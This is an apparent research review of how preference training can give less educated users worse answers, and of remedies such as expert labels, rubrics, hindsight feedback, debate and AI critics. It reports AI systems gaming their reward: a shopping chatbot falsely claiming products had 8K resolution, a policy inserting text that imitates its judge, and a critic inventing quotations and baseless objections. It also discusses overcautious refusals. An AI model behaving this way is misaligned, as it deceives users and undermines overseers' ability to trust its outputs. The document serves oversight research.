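Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI compared four models before and after reinforcement learning and found that harmful gender stereotypes became roughly 3 to 12 times weaker. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini responded to the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and one about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. Afterward, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. In this case, reinforcement learning made the answers more accurate and less dependent on the user's name. The earlier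 versions had already been trained on example answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the stereotypes came from those examples or from pretraining.

Caution explains some of the refusals better than raters' errors or general stereotypes do. Developers train models to be careful about nuclear power, weapons and drugs, and Claude sometimes said that it did not want to mislead the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training might reward a model for withholding information in such cases. Preference training would then cause refusals by rewarding caution, rather than through raters' false beliefs. However, caution does not explain wrong answers to harmless science questions well, and Claude did not refuse less educated Americans more often than usual.

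Role-play could explain the mocking replies. The biography and question were a single block of first-person text, and a model might treat an exaggerated biography as a character to imitate. Vaugrante and colleagues print a reply in which Llama 3-8B, after reading about Leroy Jackson, began with "Shucks! I reckon I can give it a try!" and then correctly answered that Alabama comes before Alaska in the alphabet. Role-play can therefore change a model's voice without making its answer wrong, so evidence of imitation doesn't establish what caused the errors. An easy test of the role-play explanation would be to tell the model that the biography describes the person asking and that the model should answer in its own voice.

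Several causes may well operate together. Claude's refusals look mostly like caution, and its imitation of dialect looks like role-play. Stereotypes seem to explain its errors on science questions better than raters' misconceptions do. Raters' mistakes may still cause small differences on questions about popular misconceptions, but no published result points to them specifically.

### Comparing training stages

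Researchers could separate these causes by testing one model at each stage of its training. Existing studies of this kind measure other biases, and their results conflict on which stage matters.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tests whether a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, assigns higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to their counterparts at several stages of its later training. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference. For socioeconomic stereotypes, the model scored 0.711 after it learned from example answers, 0.716 after preference training, and 0.711 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The stereotypes were therefore strong before preference training, and later training hardly changed them.

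*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses a different measure and reports the opposite trend. The share of biased answers rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. A bias can evidently begin in pretraining and still grow at every later stage.

The content of the preference data may matter more than the preference training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a bias toward harmless options in two 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. The bias rose sharply during preference training in the version trained for chat, but stayed near its original level throughout training in the version trained for reasoning. The chat version's preference data compared replies to users, while the reasoning version's compared the work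 of a stronger and a weaker reasoner. If raters' mistakes cause worse answers for less educated users, a similar comparison should show the gap in answer quality growing only with data that compares replies to users.

For each stage s, researchers could calculate the accuracy gap between a more and a less educated user:

G(s) = accuracy for Williams − accuracy for Jimmy

They would do this separately for popular misconceptions and for ordinary exam questions, and count wrong answers and refusals separately. The effect of preference training specific to misconceptions is then

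C = [G(after) − G(before)] for misconceptions − [G(after) − G(before)] for exam questions

A positive C would fit the theory that the model learned raters' misconceptions. If the gap grew equally for both kinds of questions, preference training would have made the model worse for Jimmy in general. The other explanations lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | When the gap should appear | Expected pattern |
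|---|---|---|
| Raters' mistakes | During preference training on chat replies | More wrong answers for Jimmy, mainly where a misconception is popular |
| Stereotypes in pretraining text | Before any later training | Wrong answers on many subjects, and differences by nationality or gender |
| Caution toward vulnerable users | During training on example answers or preferences | Refusals, mainly on sensitive subjects |
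| Role-play | At any stage, including pretraining | Imitation of the user's voice, and a smaller gap with realistic biographies or an instruction not to imitate |

A model that has only finished pretraining continues text and does not yet act as an assistant. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* used a question-and-answer format for this reason. If Jimmy's biography appears above the question, such a model might answer as Jimmy. The prompt would have to make clear that someone else is answering, or role-play would look like a stereotype.

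The comparison should also include both realistic biographies written by real people and exaggerated ones like those in earlier studies. If the gap appears only with the exaggerated ones, it is probably weak evidence about ordinary users.

Timing alone would not show that raters' mistakes caused the gap, since preference training can also reward caution or teach simpler answers that leave something out. It would help to compare ratings from prompt writers with ratings from randomly assigned people, as in the proposed test of reward models. If the gap on misconceptions grew more in a model trained on the prompt writers' ratings than in one trained on the other ratings, raters' mistakes would be the likely cause.

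Such an experiment would need more questions than TruthfulQA contains. Suppose a model answers correctly for only one of the two users on 12% of questions, and preference training widens the accuracy gap between them by two percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that change would require about 4,700 questions on misconceptions alone, if the results at the two stages are independent. With TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the change would have to be nearly five points to be detected as reliably, about twice the gap between Claude's two American users.

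## Labels from experts and from better-informed raters

If models learn from raters' mistakes to give less educated users worse answers, labels from people who make fewer mistakes should help. Randomly assigning raters to prompts should also help, for a different reason.

In the invented statue example, experts prefer the true answer with probability e and novices with probability n. Let w_W be the experts' share of the ratings on prompts in Williams's style, and w_J their share on prompts in Jimmy's. The true answer then wins more often for Williams than for Jimmy by

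(w_W − w_J)(e − n)

With the earlier numbers, this is (0.8 − 0.2)(0.9 − 0.3), or 36 percentage points. Random assignment makes the first factor zero, and expert labels make the second zero. If every rater is equally likely to recognize the true answer, Jimmy's style no longer predicts an error.

| How often novices prefer the truth | True answer wins if people mostly rate their own style (Williams, Jimmy) | True answer wins with random assignment, half experts |
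|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78%, 42% | 60% for both |
| 70%, with better information | 86%, 74% | 80% for both |
| 90%, as often as experts | 90%, 90% | 90% for both |

Once novice raters are right 70% of the time, the true answer wins in both styles even without random assignment, so raters can protect Jimmy without becoming experts.

### Random assignment

A company that already pays separate raters can assign them randomly at little extra cost, just by making sure that a prompt's subject and style don't determine who rates the answers. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) treats crowdsourced datasets as randomized experiments because annotators receive their texts at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard.

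However, random assignment does not stop raters from choosing a simpler answer on Jimmy's behalf. It also does not work for thumbs-up ratings, because only the person who asked for an answer reacts to it.

The raters' average error also remains. Given the shares in the Bangalore study of medical advice, graduates would have to supply more than 61% of the ratings for the correct advice to win.

### Specialists who compare answers

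The most direct remedy is to hire raters who know the subject. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Raters of science and mathematics answers had degrees in relevant subjects, and raters of code had worked as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and they could search the web but not use language models. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those differed widely.

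The team then trained reward models on different parts of the data, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter model. It tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error, and in its hard cases the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Ratings used | Pairs in the dataset | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard cases | JudgeBench |
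|---|---|---|---|---|
| General topics, no specialist requirement | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics, by degree holders | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code, by software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |

The reward model trained on the science specialists' ratings was about as good as the one trained on the general raters' ratings, though it used roughly a quarter as many pairs. But the groups rated different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

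The reward model trained on the engineers' ratings did worst on coding, where one would expect it to do best. On JudgeBench's coding questions, it chose the correct program only 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was their instructions, which told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench counts only correctness. Ratings from experts who know which program works can still teach a reward model to prefer the tidier one.

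No published study appears to have trained one reward model on experts' labels and another on non-experts' labels for the same answers, then compared how truthful the resulting policies were. The closest match, *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024), trained separate copies of a small language model on labels from different sources to identify what customers use a product for. The copies trained on labels from two crowdwork companies did significantly worse than the one trained on experts' labels. The crowdworkers had found uses in about 24% and 18% of the reviews, compared with the experts' 30%, so they seem to have missed information. This shows that raters' omissions can carry over into a model, but extracting facts from reviews doesn't involve choosing between a true answer and a pleasing but false one.

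### Specialists who write the scoring criteria

Experts can also decide in advance what a good answer must contain, and leave the checking to an AI judge. A list of such criteria is called a rubric. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

A criterion that requires any mention of paint would count against "white" no matter who asked. The expert has to write it only once to score thousands of answers.

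The best-known rubrics of this kind come from HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, some of which subtract points. It also reports that the AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

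*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such criteria also work as a training reward. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of these conversations and evaluated it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
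| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having a checklist at all. Expert knowledge added about three or four points, whether it came from a reference answer or from rubrics that physicians wrote. The test scored answers with HealthBench's criteria, which probably favored models trained on similar criteria.

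Writing a rubric for every question is expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a reusable set of criteria trained models about as well as human-written rubrics for each question, at much lower cost. *ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps only criteria that three different language models proposed independently. Two medical experts found these more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. Requiring agreement removes criteria peculiar to one model, but it won't remove an error that all three make.

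Sound criteria can still produce bad answers when a developer just adds up the points. Suppose a rubric gives five points for referring a patient to the emergency room and one point for each of ten minor tips. An answer with all ten tips and no referral scores 10 out of 15, while an answer with the referral and three tips scores 8.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training raised the model's score on detailed HealthBench rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 and made its answers four times as long. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on for judging whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user. Given only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury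 the referral in text.

The researchers grouped related criteria so that an answer earned credit only if it met all of them. They also added conditions that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. These changes raised the second score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Burying a warning among thirty tips may harm less educated readers most, because they are less likely to know which tip matters, but the study did not test this.

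### Saving experts for part of the data

Experts don't have to label everything. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the better answer in every pair, then trained a reward model on those choices. A label was more likely to be wrong when the reward model scored the chosen answer only slightly above the rejected one, or below it. People corrected labels among these pairs, and the team retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

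On Anthropic's crowdworker data and a set of Reddit summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. If an expert label cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, having experts label 7% of the pairs would cost 70% as much as having ordinary raters label all of them.

However, the experiment measured agreement with human preferences, not facts. The method also looks for labels that conflict with the general pattern, and labels based on a popular misconception may fit that pattern. If the language model confidently and consistently chose "white", the reward model would learn to score it much higher than the alternative, and no expert would see the pair. A company worried about misconceptions would have to send experts some confidently labeled pairs too.

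A small set of expert labels can also show which ordinary ratings to trust. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) weighted 155,577 votes from the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to train a reward model. They adjusted the weights to improve the model's performance on 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. This reduced the model's loss on other comparisons of the same kind by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted votes had been little help on these subjects, with a loss of about 0.68, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

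Whether reweighting helps Jimmy depends on the prompts in the trusted set. Driss and colleagues also used a trusted set of votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts. Weights chosen for that set would favor accuracy on questions that sound like Williams's and could discard much of the evidence about questions that sound like Jimmy's.

### More time and reference material

Raters might also do better with more time and access to sources. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to look things up but still missed errors, so permission alone isn't enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who had no AI help with fact-checking and background knowledge produced worse labels than a language model guided by human-checked examples, particularly on tasks with objective answers.

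Reference material probably works best when it addresses the specific mistake, as the short explanations in the Bangalore study did. A company could attach a similar note to each comparison where it knows of a popular misconception, so that an expert only has to write the note and ordinary raters can label the comparison.

We know less about the effect of working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether the same rater's labels shift with their state and working conditions. If tired raters favor answers that are easier to read, slower and better-paid work might remove that bias as well as random mistakes.

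### Judgments made after the outcome

People without expertise can sometimes recognize bad advice after following it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* to train chatbots that advised customers on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see each product's features, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask which models had it.

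A larger language model played the customers and compared the chatbot's replies. In one version of the training, it judged the replies right after the conversation. In the other, it first found out whether the product it had bought met the customer's needs. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight learned to say that none of them had it.

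The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots. A purchase scored −1 if it did not meet the shopper's requirement and up to 1 if it did, depending on price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
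| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers were equally happy with both chatbots until they learned the outcome, so their immediate ratings could not have shown which one was misleading them. Training on hindsight also helped somewhat on other tasks. On a benchmark for invented facts, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight 0.50.

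Rating answers in hindsight reduces the difference between experts and novices without the need to hire experts, since anyone can see that a television lacks a feature they asked for. But the training labels came from a simulated customer, and the study did not compare shoppers by education. The method also requires an outcome that exposes the error. Jimmy may never experience any consequence of believing that ancient statues were white. Hindsight may even raise the rating of wrong advice. A cold clears up by itself, so a patient who was told to take antibiotics for it may rate that advice higher a week later.

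### Disagreement among experts

Experts also disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined how and why in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, using 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If all of this disagreement came from independent mistakes, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time, and a company would need about 1.8 times as many judgments as it would from physicians who made no mistakes.

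Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Expert labels could be noisier for less educated users if their questions leave out more of what a physician needs to know. The correct answer would then have a smaller lead over the others, even if no expert held a misconception. Asking the user for the missing facts before anyone rates an answer might help more than hiring another physician.

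Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped the pairs on which experts disagreed most. Dropping such pairs makes a dataset look more reliable, but it also removes some of the difficult questions on which a reward model most needs training.

On some subjects, nobody can judge answers reliably. One proposal is peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict the answers of others, without a known truth. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), researchers trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on pairs ranked by these scores, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Scoring with a 135-million-parameter model worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. But the questions had known answers, which the researchers withheld from training. If most of the models shared a misconception, their answers might predict one another well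 and still be wrong.

### Expert tastes and users' votes

Experts may also prefer answers written for people like themselves. Physicians could agree that two answers are correct and still choose the more technical one, which a patient might misunderstand. Telling the physicians about the patient would help them choose a clearer answer, but it might also lead them to prefer one that omits information they think the patient doesn't need. A company could separate accuracy from clarity by having experts check answers for accuracy and completeness without seeing who asked, then asking people with backgrounds like the user's which of the accurate answers they understand best.

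Experts also can't speak for everyone on matters of taste or personal need. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters to reduce inappropriate agreement. They also recommend checking and reweighting the data according to whether users' claims are valid. A representative group makes sense for questions about values, but it would reproduce the majority's mistake on a factual question that most people get wrong.

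Expert labels protect users only as long as they determine the reward. If a product keeps learning from thumbs-up ratings, those ratings can bring back the link between a user's style and a rater's mistakes. For some purposes, though, users are the better judges. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that people now ask about so many subjects that hired raters may not know the topic, but that a company can't control how carefully its users compare answers. It therefore estimates each user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger of two models, since careless users would choose between them at random. This could filter out careless votes, but it may miss those of an attentive user who sincerely believes that the statues were white.

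## Debate and AI critique as aids to the rater

Experts are expensive, and scarce in some subjects. Another approach keeps ordinary raters but has AI systems point out what they might miss. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the rater chooses, while in critique, a model lists an answer's flaws. Either could protect Jimmy if it led novice raters to prefer the true answer more than half the time, because a reward model that sorted raters by writing style could then no longer rank the misconception above the true answer.

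### How a debate produces a label

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed the method. In the statue example, one copy of a language model would defend "painted" and another "white". Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they present evidence and attack each other's arguments for several rounds. The debater for "white" might point to the bare marble in museums. Its opponent could reply that paint wears off and quote a laboratory report on traces of pigment. If the debate is about a text, a program can mark the quotations that match it word for word. A judge who knows less than the debaters then picks a winner.

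The verdict can become an ordinary preference label, with "painted" as the chosen answer and "white" as the rejected one. It can also serve directly as the debaters' reward, as the 2018 paper proposed. The debate is zero-sum, and both debaters train to win. After training, the model can answer users without holding a debate.

Suppose the judge picks the true answer with probability p. A debater that can choose its side then wins with probability p if it defends the truth and 1 − p if it defends the falsehood, so training favors honesty only when p is above one half. "AI safety via debate" centrally claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer often needs other false statements to support it, and the opponent only has to expose one of them. If the claim holds, then once neither debater can improve by changing strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

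This requires an honest debater skilled enough to find the flaw, and a judge who can follow the explanation and is willing to act on it. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that nobody finds the mistake in the time available. The theory describes successfully trained debaters, but most experiments have used models that had never trained for debate.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a worst-case version of RLHF, because a rater who can't tell true from false teaches a model only to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether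 to accept one chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as Jimmy is when he hears no argument against "white".

### Judges who could not see the text

Michael and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They used difficult questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Wen and colleagues later used to study misled raters. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, and could end the session or accept a small point penalty for another round.

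Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that led to a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of errors arose because the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence. The researchers infer that more skillful debaters should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When GPT-4 argued instead, however, debate was no better than consultancy.

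In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by having them write 16 versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive one. The main debater was GPT-4-Turbo. Debates lasted three rounds and, like consultancies, were limited to 900 words in total. For human judges, the team selected 21 paid annotators from a group of 30, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

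| Judges and debaters | Without help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not reported | 74% | 84% | Not reported |
| People judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |
| AI judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

If the human judges in the second row were equally accurate on every question, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their choices would put the correct answer 0.4 points ahead without help, 1.3 points ahead with consultancy and 2.0 points ahead with debate. (The 89% comes from earlier readers who had the text, not from these judges.)

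Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. More persuasive consultants made the verdicts less accurate. These results support the prediction of Michael and colleagues and suggest that training a model to win approval is less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent can reply.

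These judges lacked information, but they had no reason to believe the wrong answer, because the stories were fiction. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues held, the judge first gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Someone who has always pictured Greek statues as white marble starts with a mistaken belief. The experiments show that debate can inform people, but they don't settle whether it can change their minds.

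### When the judge already has the evidence

Much of debate's advantage in these experiments could come from the quotations, which gave judges some of the text they lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks where debaters and judges had the same information. They tested nine sets of two-option questions, including sets on mathematics, science, logic and images. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

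Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. But as the researchers acknowledge, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is harder to beat. Debate did so when the judge could not see the article that a question was about, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On the tasks without hidden information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone. One of these tasks was TruthfulQA, whose questions about popular misconceptions resemble the one about statues, though the researchers paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, not necessarily the most tempting.

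The researchers also let the consultant choose its answer, as a chatbot does. Judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reward a model as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When an opponent argued against the consultant, judges followed its choice less often, which made them slightly less accurate when it was right but much more accurate when it was wrong.

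### Judges with beliefs of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examines whether debate helps people judge factual claims on which they strongly disagree. Two groups recruited online, one with mainstream views on COVID-19 and the other with skeptical views, judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy among both skeptics and people with mainstream views, but it helped the mainstream group more. It also reduced harmful changes of mind in the mainstream group, while skeptics changed their minds in similar ways under both methods. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

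This is the closest of these experiments to the situation of a rater with a misconception, and it is only partly encouraging. If debate helps well-informed raters more than others, it could widen the gap between Williams's and Jimmy's labels even as both improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts prefer the true answer 70% of the time and novices 30%, and that people mostly rate prompts in their own style, as in the earlier example. The true answer then wins 62% of comparisons for Williams and 38% for Jimmy. If debate raises the experts to 90% and the novices to 45%, the true answer wins 81% for Williams and 54% for Jimmy. The gap grows from 24 to 27 points, but the misconception no longer scores higher than the true answer for Jimmy.

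Skepticism about COVID-19 does not measure education or competence, however, and someone who distrusts official sources may be harder to persuade than someone who has never read about ancient paint. The short explanations that changed many people's preferences in the Bangalore study worked much like one side of a debate, since they addressed why people preferred the wrong treatment.

### Critique without a full debate

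A rater may only need to be told what is wrong with an answer. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained through RLHF to write criticisms of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring language model errors. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI had paid to review code. It found errors in hundreds of examples from ChatGPT's training data that raters had called "flawless", and most of these examples were not about code.

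The critic also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. Contractors working with it found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A novice who can't check the code, as these contractors could, might not be able to filter out false objections.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when an AI judge benefits from a critic. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it, and a critic decided whether to agree. The consultancy version had no critic. Neither side had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in earlier work. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which measures how well the judge identifies both correct and incorrect solutions.

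| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, which is worse than withholding a reward from a correct one.

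A critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. Neither condition held in the two pairs where the critic did not help. The judges checked solutions much less often after a critique, and took the critic's disagreement itself as evidence. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the same could happen with human novices, who may accept a critic's objection because it sounds knowledgeable.

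Rebuttals added almost nothing. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit at a lower cost, which matters to a company that needs labels for tens of thousands of comparisons. Critique also handles omissions better than asking the rater to choose between two opposing answers. If a short reply to Jimmy leaves out a drug interaction, a critic can point this out to a rater who has never heard of the interaction and would not notice the omission.

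### Training on the verdicts

More accurate judgments are only a first step, because a policy trained on them may learn to exploit the errors that remain. Research on this began with small models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training debaters against copies of themselves on QuALITY questions. The judge sees only the passages they quote. The paper measured how accurate the judge's verdicts became, but for the worry about Jimmy, it matters more whether the policy's own answers become more accurate.

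Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

In the ordinary version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favorable votes was the reward, r. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which saw the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r.

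Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its answers eventually became less accurate. The policy learned to insert text that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained such text by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy remained near its peak. Developers with no answer key need that stability because they can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop training at that point.

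The peak was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch of examples trained the policy to write solutions.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but it did not become honest. It also learned to object to ambiguous wording, and it rarely acknowledged that a solution was correct, even when its prompt told it to. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favored long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by having it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic invented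 quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the policy reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

The researchers also had the judge choose between two solutions without a critic, as raters often do in ordinary preference training. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution, because the judge based its choice partly on things other than correctness. Comparing two answers therefore does not by itself protect a novice from a polished but wrong answer.

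Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment with smaller models, in which the policy's answers became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections. A policy can evidently improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. If the critic attacks every solution, correct solutions may still survive more often than incorrect ones, and training uses the resulting difference in reward.

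Sampling many solutions and keeping the one the judge rates highest is a way to study the same question with fewer resources. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and weaker open models as judges, using 28 questions in programming, puzzles and formal mathematics. On programming and formal mathematics, keeping the judge's top-rated answer reduced accuracy, and adding a critic countered this. Selecting the critic's most effective objections brought no clear further gain, so a critic that is only prompted may be enough. Letting the proposer reply in a further round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematics. With so few questions, small differences between these methods could easily be due to chance.

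These training experiments all use problems with definite answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or plausible ones when no clear truth exists. The statue question has a factual answer, but the evidence for it is reports and expert opinion, which a judge cannot check as it would a calculation.

### Judgments without an answer key

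AI systems that help or replace raters need good judgment where no program can check the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only the judgments in which the researchers said they were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, the models had to pick the proposal the researchers had preferred.

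The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The 60% may be partly luck, because if all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have scored that high about half the time. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain their results.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether a proposal would succeed, and the models judged the proposals without a debate. Its subject is also very different from the textbook facts on which Jimmy and Williams might get different answers. But it shows that models that write excellent code and proofs can still judge quality poorly in an area where even experts often disagree. So a developer can't assume a capable model will be a reliable critic or judge of, say, how much medical detail to leave out for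 a patient with little schooling.

### Who the judge thinks is asking

Debate addresses the raters' lack of knowledge, so it could raise the share of novices who choose the true answer. In the original statue example, experts are right 90% of the time and supply a fifth of the ratings on prompts like Jimmy's. Debate would only have to raise the novices' rate from 30% to just over 40% for "painted" to win on those prompts.

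Debate does less to help judges who choose on someone else's behalf. Suppose they again choose between the dense paragraph about pigment and the plain sentence saying that the statues were white. The debater for the sentence can argue that Jimmy would learn nothing from the paragraph. That may be true, and the opponent cannot refute it by quoting a laboratory report. The point is irrelevant to which answer is correct, but it might persuade a judge who has to decide which answer is more helpful to Jimmy. More debate could therefore make the judge favor the plain sentence more, by raising a consideration the judge would not have thought of.

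The instructions therefore matter as much as the debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told their judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct, an instruction that raters in ordinary preference training don't get. As with expert labels, a company could hide the user's biography while the judge decides which answer is correct, and use the full prompt only to decide how to phrase it. This would not work where the biography changes the right answer, as when a patient mentions a pregnancy.

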